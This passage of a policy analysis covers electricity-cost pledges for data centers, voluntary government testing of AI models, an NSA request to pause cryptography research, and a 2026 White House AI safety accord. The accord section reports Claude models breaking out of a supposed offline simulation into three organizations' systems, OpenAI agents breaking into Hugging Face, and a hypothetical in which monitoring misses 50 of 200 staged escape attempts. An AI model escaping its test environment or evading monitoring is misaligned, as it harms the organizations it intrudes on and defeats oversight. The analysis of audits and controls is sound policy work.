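| Data center never opens, but the company must pay anyway | $300 million | $1.8 billion | None |

The pledge's third promise is that companies will pay for the power infrastructure built for a data center even if the data center never opens, which lawyers call a "take-or-pay" term. Such terms protect households only while the contract lasts. If the plant and line take 30 years to pay off and the company's contract ends after 15, other customers could have to pay half of the original $3 billion.

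A data center can also lower bills under the ordinary rules. If the utility had spare capacity and needed only $100 million a year of new equipment, the average cost would fall to $190 million per gigawatt and each household would save $30. Claims that data centers reduce other customers' bills usually depend on this effect, or on the company agreeing to pay more than it costs to serve.

The example leaves out the wholesale market. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants for being available in future years, and extra demand can raise the price of all the capacity it buys, including capacity from old plants. If a region buys 100 gigawatts and new data centers raise the price by $5 million per gigawatt, the total bill rises by $500 million, and other customers pay most of the increase.

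PJM's independent market monitor attributed to data centers $6.3 billion of the costs in the latest capacity auction and nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions, as Howland (2026) reports in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*. A company could pay for its own plant and line and still add to these charges, especially if its data center opened before the plant. None of the five promises includes compensating other customers for those added charges.

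### The evidence that companies already pay

In July the administration published a list of deals as proof that the pledge was working, in the White House's *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026). It included:

- at least $1.4 billion for customers in Indiana over 15 years, from the utility NiSource's arrangements with Amazon and Google's parent company;
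- about $2 billion in benefits for customers in Mississippi, from Entergy's agreement with Amazon;
- Meta's payment of all the costs of connecting its data center in Louisiana;
- a 900-megawatt campus in Abilene, Texas, that the developer Crusoe is powering with its own gas generators and batteries.

These deals are better evidence than the pledge, because a utility can enforce a contract. But the dollar figures are projections, and the deals cover different costs. Meta's "costs to connect" a data center, for instance, may not include the power plants that supply it.

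The list also does not show that the pledge caused the deals. At the March signing, Google said it was affirming a "long-held commitment", and Entergy's chief executive said the utility had already worked with state leaders on agreements to protect customers. When Oklahoma Gas & Electric joined in July, it cited a tariff it had already proposed for large customers, according to the White House's *President Trump Unites Industry and State Leaders to Protect American Ratepayers* (2026).

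In August, five months after the first companies signed, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies wrote that households were still paying part of the transmission costs driven by data centers, in a note about Pennsylvania quoted by Utility Dive. No federal agency appears to have published a record of which promises each signer has kept, and the July list covers only a few projects.

### Federal rules on who pays

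FERC has done the most at the federal level to make the promises binding. On June 18, 2026, it ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules for connecting customers that need at least 50 megawatts, or propose better ones. White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules* explains that FERC wants each of these customers to have a cost recovery agreement, with a minimum payment toward the grid backed by financial security. Other customers would then be less likely to pay for upgrades if a data center arrived late or not at all.

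This resembles the pledge's second and third promises, but the Energy Department had asked FERC to act in October 2025, more than four months before the signing. FERC also left states to decide how retail customers share the costs. Consumer advocates from five states complained that its order to PJM did not settle who pays for network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

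Five grid operators filed their proposed reforms in November (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). Other parties had 30 days to comment, so the new rules were not yet in force in early December.

A dispute in Wisconsin shows that parties can agree a company should pay its data centers' full costs and still disagree about what it owes. Microsoft told FERC that, as a signer of the pledge, it was "fully committed" to paying for infrastructure related to its data centers, but it objected to the agreements that the transmission company ATC had negotiated with an affiliated utility. Microsoft said it could end up paying twice for some costs, that a fee for leaving early would give ATC a windfall, and that the agreements did not prevent other customers from paying too. ATC and the utility replied that the agreements would protect those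 customers.

PJM has had similar trouble with a special purchase of new power. In January 2026, before the pledge, the White House and governors in the region agreed on a plan for more than $15 billion of new generation, with data centers paying for the plants built for them whether or not they used the power, according to EPA (2026). PJM intended to start taking offers on September 30. On September 29, FERC accepted only part of the plan, mainly because of concerns about how PJM would divide the costs. PJM (2026) filed an amended version on October 29 and now hopes to start on March 1, 2027.

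The delay may have kept PJM from procuring far more power than it needs. PJM originally wanted about 6,800 megawatts, but utilities have since lowered their forecasts of demand from large customers. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM might now need as little as 630 megawatts. At the $2.5 billion per gigawatt assumed in the example, the difference would be about $15 billion in plants. A promise to pay for unused power is most valuable when forecasts change this much, provided that someone can enforce it.

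### States and Congress

Pennsylvania uses consent orders to make data center developers' voluntary promises legally enforceable. Under an executive order that Governor Josh Shapiro signed in August 2026, developers of data centers above 25 megawatts can get faster state permits if they sign a consent order. The consent order requires them to pay all the costs their projects cause and use new power supplies from the same part of PJM's grid. Developers can refuse to sign, but the state will then not consider their applications until they have all their local permits. Shapiro also barred state agencies from signing confidential agreements with data center developers.

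Other states have tried legislation. A 2026 Maryland law requires data centers to pay their own grid costs, according to Energy Storage Wire's *Maryland RELIEF Act Bars Data Center Grid Costs from Utility Bills*. New Jersey's General Assembly passed a bill in March that would require special rates for data centers of 100 megawatts or more, according to WHYY's *N.J. General Assembly passes bill requiring large data centers to pay*. On the day Duke Energy signed its pledge, McLaughlin (2026) reported in *NC leaders push Duke Energy* that North Carolina's governor and attorney general had asked the utility to turn it into enforceable protections.

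Congress has considered a weaker measure, the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would require state regulators to consider making data centers pay for grid upgrades. Regulators would have to begin within a year and finish within two, but could then decide to change nothing. The House voted 417 to 3 for the bill in September. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer called it "toothless". It failed to advance in the Senate on September 30, getting 57 of the 60 votes it needed, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026).

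Democrats preferred a bill by Senator Martin Heinrich, but Republicans blocked it. The bill would require large customers to finance the grid equipment they need and give them reliable transmission service in return. Majority Leader John Thune accused Democrats of denying his party a win in an election year.

### How fast companies can add power

A company that pays all its power costs can still raise electricity prices if its data center opens before its power plant. Jon Gordon of Advanced Energy United, a clean energy trade group, doubts that companies can build plants fast enough to relieve the grid, according to The Decoder's *Tech giants make non-binding White House pledge*. He notes that the administration favors gas over wind and solar, which are quicker to build. At the Paducah campus, whose developers cite the pledge, the gas plant could open four years after the data center.

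In May, Goldman Sachs forecast that American data centers would need 66 gigawatts of power in 2027, up from 31 in 2025. Corporate energy buyers say they are already investing heavily and that permits are holding them back. In *A Pledge for Power*, their trade association, CEBA, asked officials at every level to stop politicizing permits.

Data centers could also use less power when supplies are tight. In tests, operators have cut a data center's demand by up to 40 percent by slowing or moving some of its computing. The pledge offers backup generators but not such cuts. Isaac Barrow of Portland General Electric, an Oregon utility, said the usual bill credits were too small to persuade AI companies to interrupt such profitable work, and that faster grid connections would be a better incentive.

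Some utilities want more than a promise. Silicon Valley Power, a California utility with 58 data centers, is willing to offer data centers faster connections and extra capacity only if it can cut off their power itself. Its chief operating officer, Chris Karwick, calls that condition "non-negotiable" and would put it in the connection agreement.

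## Government testing of AI models by voluntary agreement

The Commerce Department has signed agreements with AI companies that let the government test their models before release. Unlike the companies' electricity pledge, these agreements are not fully public. Federal testers had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. In June 2026 President Trump also gave a leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems.

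### The agreements with the Commerce Department

The AI Safety Institute signed the first two agreements, memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The Biden administration had created the institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. The memoranda were meant to give the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

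On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to follow Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk identifies those earlier partnerships as the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which brings the total to five companies.

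CAISI tests models for capabilities and risks that affect national security, both before and after release. Companies often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can directly measure whether a model could help with a cyberattack, for example, even if it would normally refuse. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

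NIST did not say what legal form the agreements take. If they are memoranda like the 2024 versions, a company could probably stop providing models without breaking a legal duty, whereas cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) would bind both sides. NIST said the drafters wanted the flexibility to respond rapidly to advances in AI, which fits a memorandum better. But a company that hands over a model without its safeguards would want enforceable limits on who can use it, so there may be a separate, binding confidentiality agreement.

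NIST mentioned no payment by either side. Presumably its appropriation pays the testers' salaries and the companies provide the models for free.

The government has published some test results. In late 2024 the AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart released joint reports on one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. But NIST's May release did not list the 40 or more evaluations, some of which covered unreleased models. NIST said the agreements encourage "voluntary product improvements", so a company can decide whether to act on a finding. Outsiders cannot tell how often companies have acted on findings.

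### The June 2026 order on powerful models

Trump created a second route for testing on June 2, 2026, with Executive Order 14409. The White House had invited AI executives in late May and then abruptly postponed a nearly identical order, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Politico had already published a leaked draft on May 22, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026).

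The order deals with "covered frontier models", whose ability to carry out cyberattacks or find security flaws passes a threshold that the government keeps secret. Its main parts, as printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), are:

| Part of the order | Agencies in charge | What companies must do | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
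| Deciding which models are "covered" | NSA's director, after consulting other officials | Nothing; they may ask for a decision | Tests and threshold are classified |
| Early government access to covered models | Treasury, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Nothing; access is voluntary | Framework not published |
| Choosing "trusted partners" that get covered models early | The government together with the developer | Nothing; cooperation is voluntary | No public list as of August 2026 |
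| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury, in consultation with NSA, CISA and the national cyber director | Nothing; participation is voluntary | Its existence and general purpose |
| Directives on the security of federal systems | CISA | Nothing; the directives bind civilian agencies | CISA was told to release them |

The Commerce Department, which signed the testing agreements, has only a consulting role in designing the new framework.

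Companies can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners, who are meant to use their own early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. If a developer plans to release a model to partners on October 31 and to everyone else on November 30, the government could have it from October 1, two months before the public.

Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing or approval before release. This limits what agencies can do under the order but doesn't remove their powers under other laws.

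In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the law firm Skadden expected companies and the government to coordinate more closely even though the framework is voluntary. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, warned companies seeking to become trusted partners that officials may ask them for sensitive information and a commitment to continue collaborating.

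### A framework that companies may join but the public may not read

The White House said it finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. According to Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, the White House had no plans to publish the framework. The Next Web reported that the framework is unclassified, though the tests and thresholds are classified.

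Keeping the thresholds secret makes sense because a foreign government could learn from them which capabilities worry the NSA, and a developer could adjust a model to score just below them. These reasons apply less to the framework. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), it was expected to cover confidentiality, intellectual property and protection against insiders, and agencies routinely publish standard terms on such subjects.

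Reports differ on which companies had seen the framework before officials briefed them on August 4. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Semafor's sources said those three companies and Meta had yet to see the details. Both reports could be right if the draft was incomplete.

Only a handful of companies attended the briefing, a source told Fortune (2026). Smaller developers and those that release their models openly worried that the framework would favor large companies with closed models. Semafor pointed out that a company that officials had not briefed might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

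Being chosen as a trusted partner also has commercial value. A security firm that gets a powerful model a month before its rivals could find and fix flaws that they can't, and advertise that it did. The government helps choose which firms get this advantage, and without a public list, a firm may not know that its rivals have it.

### The clearinghouse for software flaws

AI models can now find security flaws in software faster than people can fix them. In the order, Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse within 30 days to coordinate the search for flaws, verify them, and decide which to fix first. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on July 14, 12 days late, according to the date in K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The White House told CyberScoop that the clearinghouse was by then receiving reports of flaws and prioritizing patches.

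Suppose two companies' models find the same flaw in software that water utilities use. Without coordination, the software's maintainers might get two separate reports among hundreds of false alarms, and some utilities might not hear about the patch for weeks. Gold Eagle could combine the reports, check the flaw, and get the patch to utilities first.

A list of unpatched flaws would be very useful to an attacker, so the government has to keep it secret. But the NSA also spies by breaking into foreign computers, sometimes through such flaws. Trump did not say in the order whether agencies may use a flaw reported to the clearinghouse for that purpose while users of the affected software wait for a patch. The government has a general policy on when to disclose flaws it discovers, and it could explain publicly how that policy applies to Gold Eagle. It could also publish how many flaws companies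 report and how long patches take, without describing any of them.

### What a company risks by declining

A company can legally decline to join the framework, but it gives up a chance to learn about officials' concerns before a launch and possibly some influence over who becomes a trusted partner. The larger risk to the company comes from government powers unrelated to the framework.

The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order. On June 12 it sent Anthropic a letter telling it to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to ensure it complied. An American official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After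 Sweeping US Order* (2026). The Associated Press called the department's action the government's most significant step so far to restrict advanced models, in a report published by Broadband Breakfast as *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026).

The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company believed officials had heard of a way around Fable's safeguards, but said it had seen the method uncover only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The government did not publish its side, so outsiders could not check Anthropic's account.

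The department most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The act lets the department tell a company in a private letter that it needs a license. Officials had often sent such letters to chip exporters about particular customers, but Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

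Two weeks later, Lutnick "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" and let some companies and agencies use Mythos again (Zimmermann, 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*). Willison (2026) quotes a June 30 post in which Anthropic said the department had lifted the controls. By then, its two most advanced models had been restricted for 18 days. *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026) reports that the White House also sought limits on OpenAI's latest models in June and was criticized for it.

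Anthropic said it had worked with the US government and others for weeks before the launch to test Fable's safeguards, but taking part in voluntary testing did not protect it from a compulsory order. A company that stays out might still worry that officials would be quicker to restrict a model they hadn't seen. A company that takes part may wonder whether the testers at CAISI will share its results with the officials who control exports, since both groups answer to Lutnick.

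The episode can be read in the government's favor, because officials acted immediately on a suspected danger and withdrew the order when they were satisfied. A slower legal process might not have allowed that. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but wanted Congress to set up a transparent process based on technical facts.

### The reported request to pause cryptography research

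A few months later, while testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government, which had stronger reasons to keep this discovery quiet.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that they had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. It also reports that Google had made similar but lesser progress, and that private talks with the NSA and CAISI began in the summer.

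On December 2, 2026, the NSA urged organizations to upgrade their encryption and said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current systems, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). The next day, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the terms, as described by unnamed people familiar with the matter.

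Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement on December 5. They neither confirmed nor denied that they had received such a request.

| | The NSA's request, as reported | The companies' joint statement |
|---|---|---|
| Current research | Pause it | No pause announced |
| Further research | Only by a small team that coordinates closely with the NSA | No mention of such a team; access to the findings is restricted |
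| Publication | No terms reported | Methods and exact discovery dates withheld, after consulting the government on what to disclose |
| Security | No terms reported | Tighter security for the most capable models, and more safeguards against their helping with new attacks |

The companies may have restricted access to meet the second part of the request, but they could equally have been doing what any careful laboratory would do with such a discovery. Anthropic had taken a different approach in July, when it described in detail two less dangerous discoveries that it said did not affect any system in use.

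The companies also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They seem to have meant this as a polite objection to a pause. VandeHei wrote on December 6 that the administration had asked for a pause, but that it was unclear whether every company had complied.

By December 8 the NSA was disputing the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The headline leaves some room for interpretation, because an agency could ask for a pause in one narrow field and still truthfully say that it was not slowing AI in general. Nobody has published the request, so the public cannot check it to resolve the question.

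### When a request from a security agency is voluntary

The NSA does not appear to have a general legal power to order an American company to stop mathematical research, so OpenAI and Anthropic could legally have refused. Whether they could have refused in practice depends on what they expected to happen if they did.

The companies had reasons to be cautious even without an explicit threat. The NSA's director decides which of their future models are "covered". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, oversees the NSA and also leads the president's AI task force. The Commerce Department had shown in June that it could take a model off the market in an evening. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes a statement in which Clayton called it "critical" that the companies act responsibly, as they had promised in a September accord with the White House. The accord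 also covers company audits.

The NSA may already do more than make requests. VandeHei reports that it sometimes slows the release of models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He describes the result as "like a secret regulatory regime", but does not name the models or his sources. If he is right, some developers already face something close to the approval requirement that Trump's order does not authorize.

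There is also evidence that the companies acted partly by choice. They approached the government first, and they had their own reasons to keep the findings from spreading, since their systems and customers depend on the same encryption. They also argued publicly against slowing research three days after the NSA's warning, which they probably would not have done if they were acting purely out of fear.

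An earlier arrangement shows how a security agency can make a request easier to refuse. In 1981 a panel convened by the American Council on Education, a university association, recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publishing them. The panel's report was public, and researchers knew in advance that they could decline to send a paper or reject the agency's suggested changes. The stakes were lower then, but the panel showed that the rules for confidential cooperation can be public even when the research is kept confidential.

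Written terms would also help a company. The company could see whether the NSA was asking for a one-month or an indefinite pause, and whether the agency had any legal authority in mind. Courts distinguish persuasion from coercion, and a judge would need to know what officials said to apply that distinction.

### Early warning and public knowledge

The case for cooperating early and in private is especially strong here. A software company can usually patch a flaw in its own product, but a weakness in the mathematics behind an encryption method affects everyone who uses it, and replacing the method can take years. If the companies had published their methods as soon as they found them, attackers could have started work before most organizations knew they had to upgrade.

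Private talks gave the government time to prepare. According to VandeHei, the NSA responded to the companies' reports by issuing its warning sooner than the companies had expected, and then gave specific guidance. Anthropic and OpenAI moved the upgrade of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Despite his remark about secret regulation, VandeHei called the cooperation "smart, proactive thinking".

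But secrecy did not keep the public calm. Rumors spread before the official warnings. The NSA then called for immediate upgrades on the same day that it and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Caputo and colleagues report that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies, which rely on encryption, fell sharply.

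Outsiders still can't check the companies' most reassuring claims, that the weaknesses are no immediate threat and do not affect the newer encryption standards, because the companies have not named the affected methods. Reviery's *What OpenAI and Anthropic’s cryptography statement says, and doesn’t* (2026) points out that the claim about the newer standards is the companies' own assessment. NIST, which sets the standards, had publicly assessed research that Anthropic reported, apparently its separate, published papers, but did not say whether it had seen the unpublished findings.

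Independent experts could narrow this gap without publishing a method. Reviery notes that in November, before the joint statement, the Cryptography Incident Review Group asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had withstood attack and how much effort they had spent. The group was writing about Anthropic's published papers. Even a list of systems that resisted attack could point to the ones that did not, but the companies could show it to a few trusted cryptographers first.

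The terms of the NSA's request need less protection than the mathematics. In November, confirming a request might have alerted other governments that there was something worth looking for. That reason for secrecy became much weaker on December 2, when the NSA announced the discoveries. Since then, the agency could have published the date of any request, its legal authority, the companies' answers and its expiry date without revealing how to attack anything.

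## The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a public promise of safety controls, outside audits and board oversight. Each company arranges its own checks under the accord, whereas federal staff examine models under the voluntary testing agreements. Five of the six companies had made similar promises to the Biden administration in 2023, and researchers have since studied how well those promises were kept.

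### The commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first promises in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined in September, as the Biden White House announced at the time. Apple followed in July 2024. The eight commitments covered three subjects:

- On safety, companies would test models before release, partly with independent experts, and share information about risks with governments and one another.
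- On security, they would protect their model weights and make it easy for outsiders to report flaws.
- On public trust, they would help users recognize AI-generated content, publish what their models can and cannot do, study AI's risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

The administration called the commitments "an important bridge to government action", and the companies said they intended to follow them until regulations on the same subjects took effect. No such federal regulations followed. Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023 and Trump revoked it in January 2025, but neither president released the companies from their promises.

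The July version covered only models more powerful than any already on the market, so a company had promised nothing about a model even slightly weaker than the best one. For the September signers, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

### How well the companies kept them

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the eight commitments, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 76 percent. The whole team then settled the rest. Vague wording caused much of the disagreement. For example, the companies had promised to work on "protecting children" without saying from what.

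The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 points (83 percent). Apple did worst, with four (13 percent), though it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024.

The companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and 11 of the 16 got no points. The paper gives this average as 22.9 percent in one place, but only 17 percent fits the individual scores.

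The scores reflect only what companies had publicly disclosed. A company that protects its model weights well but keeps the details secret to thwart thieves would score zero for weight security, even though most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. Other scores are probably too generous. Companies that make no audio or image models got full marks for labeling such content. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

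A high score also does not show that the promise changed anything, because the company may already have been doing the same things. Wang and colleagues therefore recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to each company's business and publicly verifiable, for instance through a report from each company after six months.

### The four layers of the accord

The accord is less than 400 words long, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). It applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable ones available. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

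1. Internal controls: the company monitors a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. Internal monitoring: a team inside the company checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
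3. Outside audit: an independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. Board oversight: an independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

An incident at Anthropic shows why a company might need people to check its controls. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, a consultant's article (Brinsa, 2026), describes tests in which Anthropic told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The test machines were online, and the models got into the real systems of three organizations. The earliest incidents happened in April 2026, but Anthropic didn't find them until late July, after a competitor's disclosure led it to search its own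 records. A team that regularly tested whether the machines were isolated might have found the fault much sooner.

The accord is firmer than the 2023 commitments in some ways, because it includes a standing auditor and a board committee. But in 2023 the companies promised to report publicly on their models, and none of the accord's four layers includes public reporting.

### Who wrote it and who signed

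Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the accord. The idea grew out of his conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping the week before the signing, as *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and administration officials helped shape the text before the executives agreed to it at a White House lunch, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

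The accord contained no penalties and no timetable. It makes sense to involve people who run AI companies in the drafting, because they know which controls are practical, but a chief executive is unlikely to propose penalties for his own company.

The signers were Zuckerberg, Huang, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign. Both companies had signed in 2023 and scored above average.

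| Company | Score on the 2023 commitments | Signed the 2026 accord? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes |
| Google | 77% | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73% | No |
| Amazon | 67% | No |
| Meta | 67% | Yes |
| Nvidia | 50% | Yes |
| Apple | 13% | No |
| xAI | Did not sign in 2023 | Yes |

Microsoft still has its separate agreement to let the Commerce Department test its models. But neither Microsoft nor Amazon has promised under the accord to hire an outside auditor.

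Musk's company xAI is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Later White House statements therefore list SpaceX as a signer.

Trump also signed the document and compared it to a constitution, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. His signature has little legal effect because all four layers are tasks for the companies. He also told reporters that the executives had agreed to give local schools more money or help reduce energy costs near data centers. The four layers include neither promise, although four of the six companies had signed the pledge on power costs in March.

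### What "super intelligence" means in the title

The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, whereas AI developers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that would surpass human abilities. On the day of the signing, Trump issued an executive order telling federal agencies to adopt the term (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stay the same for now.

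The accord therefore covers models that companies are already building and selling. The government has not fully adopted the new name, "superintelligence", and some agencies were still using "AI" in December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

After the signing, Trump said about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". On October 4 he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force meant to coordinate among consumers, AI companies, the government and religious groups, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to lead US AI developments*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Andrew Ferguson, a vice chair, also heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection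 agency.

The task force met the six companies on December 3, 2026, and the White House published the first deadlines that evening. The table draws on Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and on the statement as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

| Step | Date | How firm is the wording? |
|---|---|---|
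| Form an internal safety team | December 31, 2026 | Companies "agreed" |
| Hire an external auditor | December 31, 2026 | Companies "agreed" |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for safety controls | December 31, 2026 | Companies "agreed" |
| Have minimum internal standards for the controls | January 31, 2027 | Companies "committed" |
| Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | January 31, 2027 | Companies "will aim to" |
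| Finish an audit | None | No commitment |

The board meeting is the only item stated as an aim, so a company that misses it could say it had tried. The lack of a deadline for the audit itself is more serious, because a company could hire an auditor on December 31, receive no findings for two years, and still have met every deadline.

The order of the dates is also a problem. An auditor hired on December 31 might have to wait a month for the standards to audit against. If the board committee met on January 31, it could review the company's compliance with standards adopted that day, probably without any findings from the auditor.

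It is also unclear how demanding the standards will be. The White House called them "internal", which suggests that each company can write its own, although the companies have agreed to develop standards together. Nvidia mainly sells chips, so it may need different controls from OpenAI. But if the standards differ too much, audit results will be hard to compare between companies.

The auditor's job has also changed slightly. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, but the White House said in December that the team and the auditor would "monitor model safety", which could require continuing access to the models rather than periodic inspections.

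### How much "morally binding" adds

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Like any voluntary commitment, it puts the companies' reputations at stake. How much it constrains them beyond that depends on who controls the audit and what happens after a bad result.

Each company hires its own auditor, just as listed companies hire the firms that audit their accounts. But financial auditors must register with an oversight board, follow common standards and publish an opinion in the company's annual report. AI auditors have no comparable system, and few organizations can do the work. One candidate is METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. METR published its report, which shows that outside evaluations can be made public.

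Under the accord, the auditor's findings go to the board committee, but the companies did not promise to send them to the task force or publish them. Companies have good reason to keep parts of an audit private, since it might describe how to get around a model's safeguards. They could still publish the auditor's name, what the auditor tested and the overall result. AI policy advocates have made a similar complaint about the government. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) calls for Trump to publish the confidential framework for reviewing models.

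Each company still decides whether to release a model. The board committee has to make sure the company fixes any problems, but the companies did not promise to delay a release until the problems are fixed. If an auditor stages 200 attempts by a model to leave its test environment and the company's monitoring catches 150, the auditor reports the 50 misses to the committee. The committee could ask for better monitoring but still let the release go ahead, and nobody outside the company would have to know.

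A board can stop a release if it wants to. In 2024, OpenAI gave a board committee the authority to delay releases, and the company halted the rollout of a new model the day before the accord. However, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's executives had dismissed staff's safety concerns months before the company's models started breaking into other organizations' systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so directors who blocked a release could lose their seats.

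The accord gives the task force no power to stop a release. To stop one, the government would first have to learn of the problem and then use another law, as the Commerce Department did when it restricted Anthropic's models in June.

### When a broken promise could break the law

Misleading customers or investors about a voluntary promise can be illegal, even though breaking the promise is not illegal in itself. The FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice. Brinsa notes that companies also need a reasonable basis for objective claims before they make them.

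A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. An AI agent that leaked customers' private images might meet this test, but general anxiety about AI would not.

The main ban on securities fraud covers false or misleading statements that would matter to an investor. A company is liable only if it knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it, and investors who sue must show that the statement cost them money. Courts usually dismiss claims based on vague optimism. A promise about the future is fraudulent only if the company did not mean to keep it or knew facts that made it misleading.

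Four possible failures under the accord would lead to quite different cases:

| What the company does | Consumer protection | Securities |
|---|---|---|
| Misses the January board meeting | Very weak case | Very weak case |
| Never hires an auditor, and never meant to | Possible case, if the promise mattered to customers | Possible case, if it mattered to investors |
| Advertises that an auditor approved its controls when none did | Strong case | Strong case if it told investors the same |
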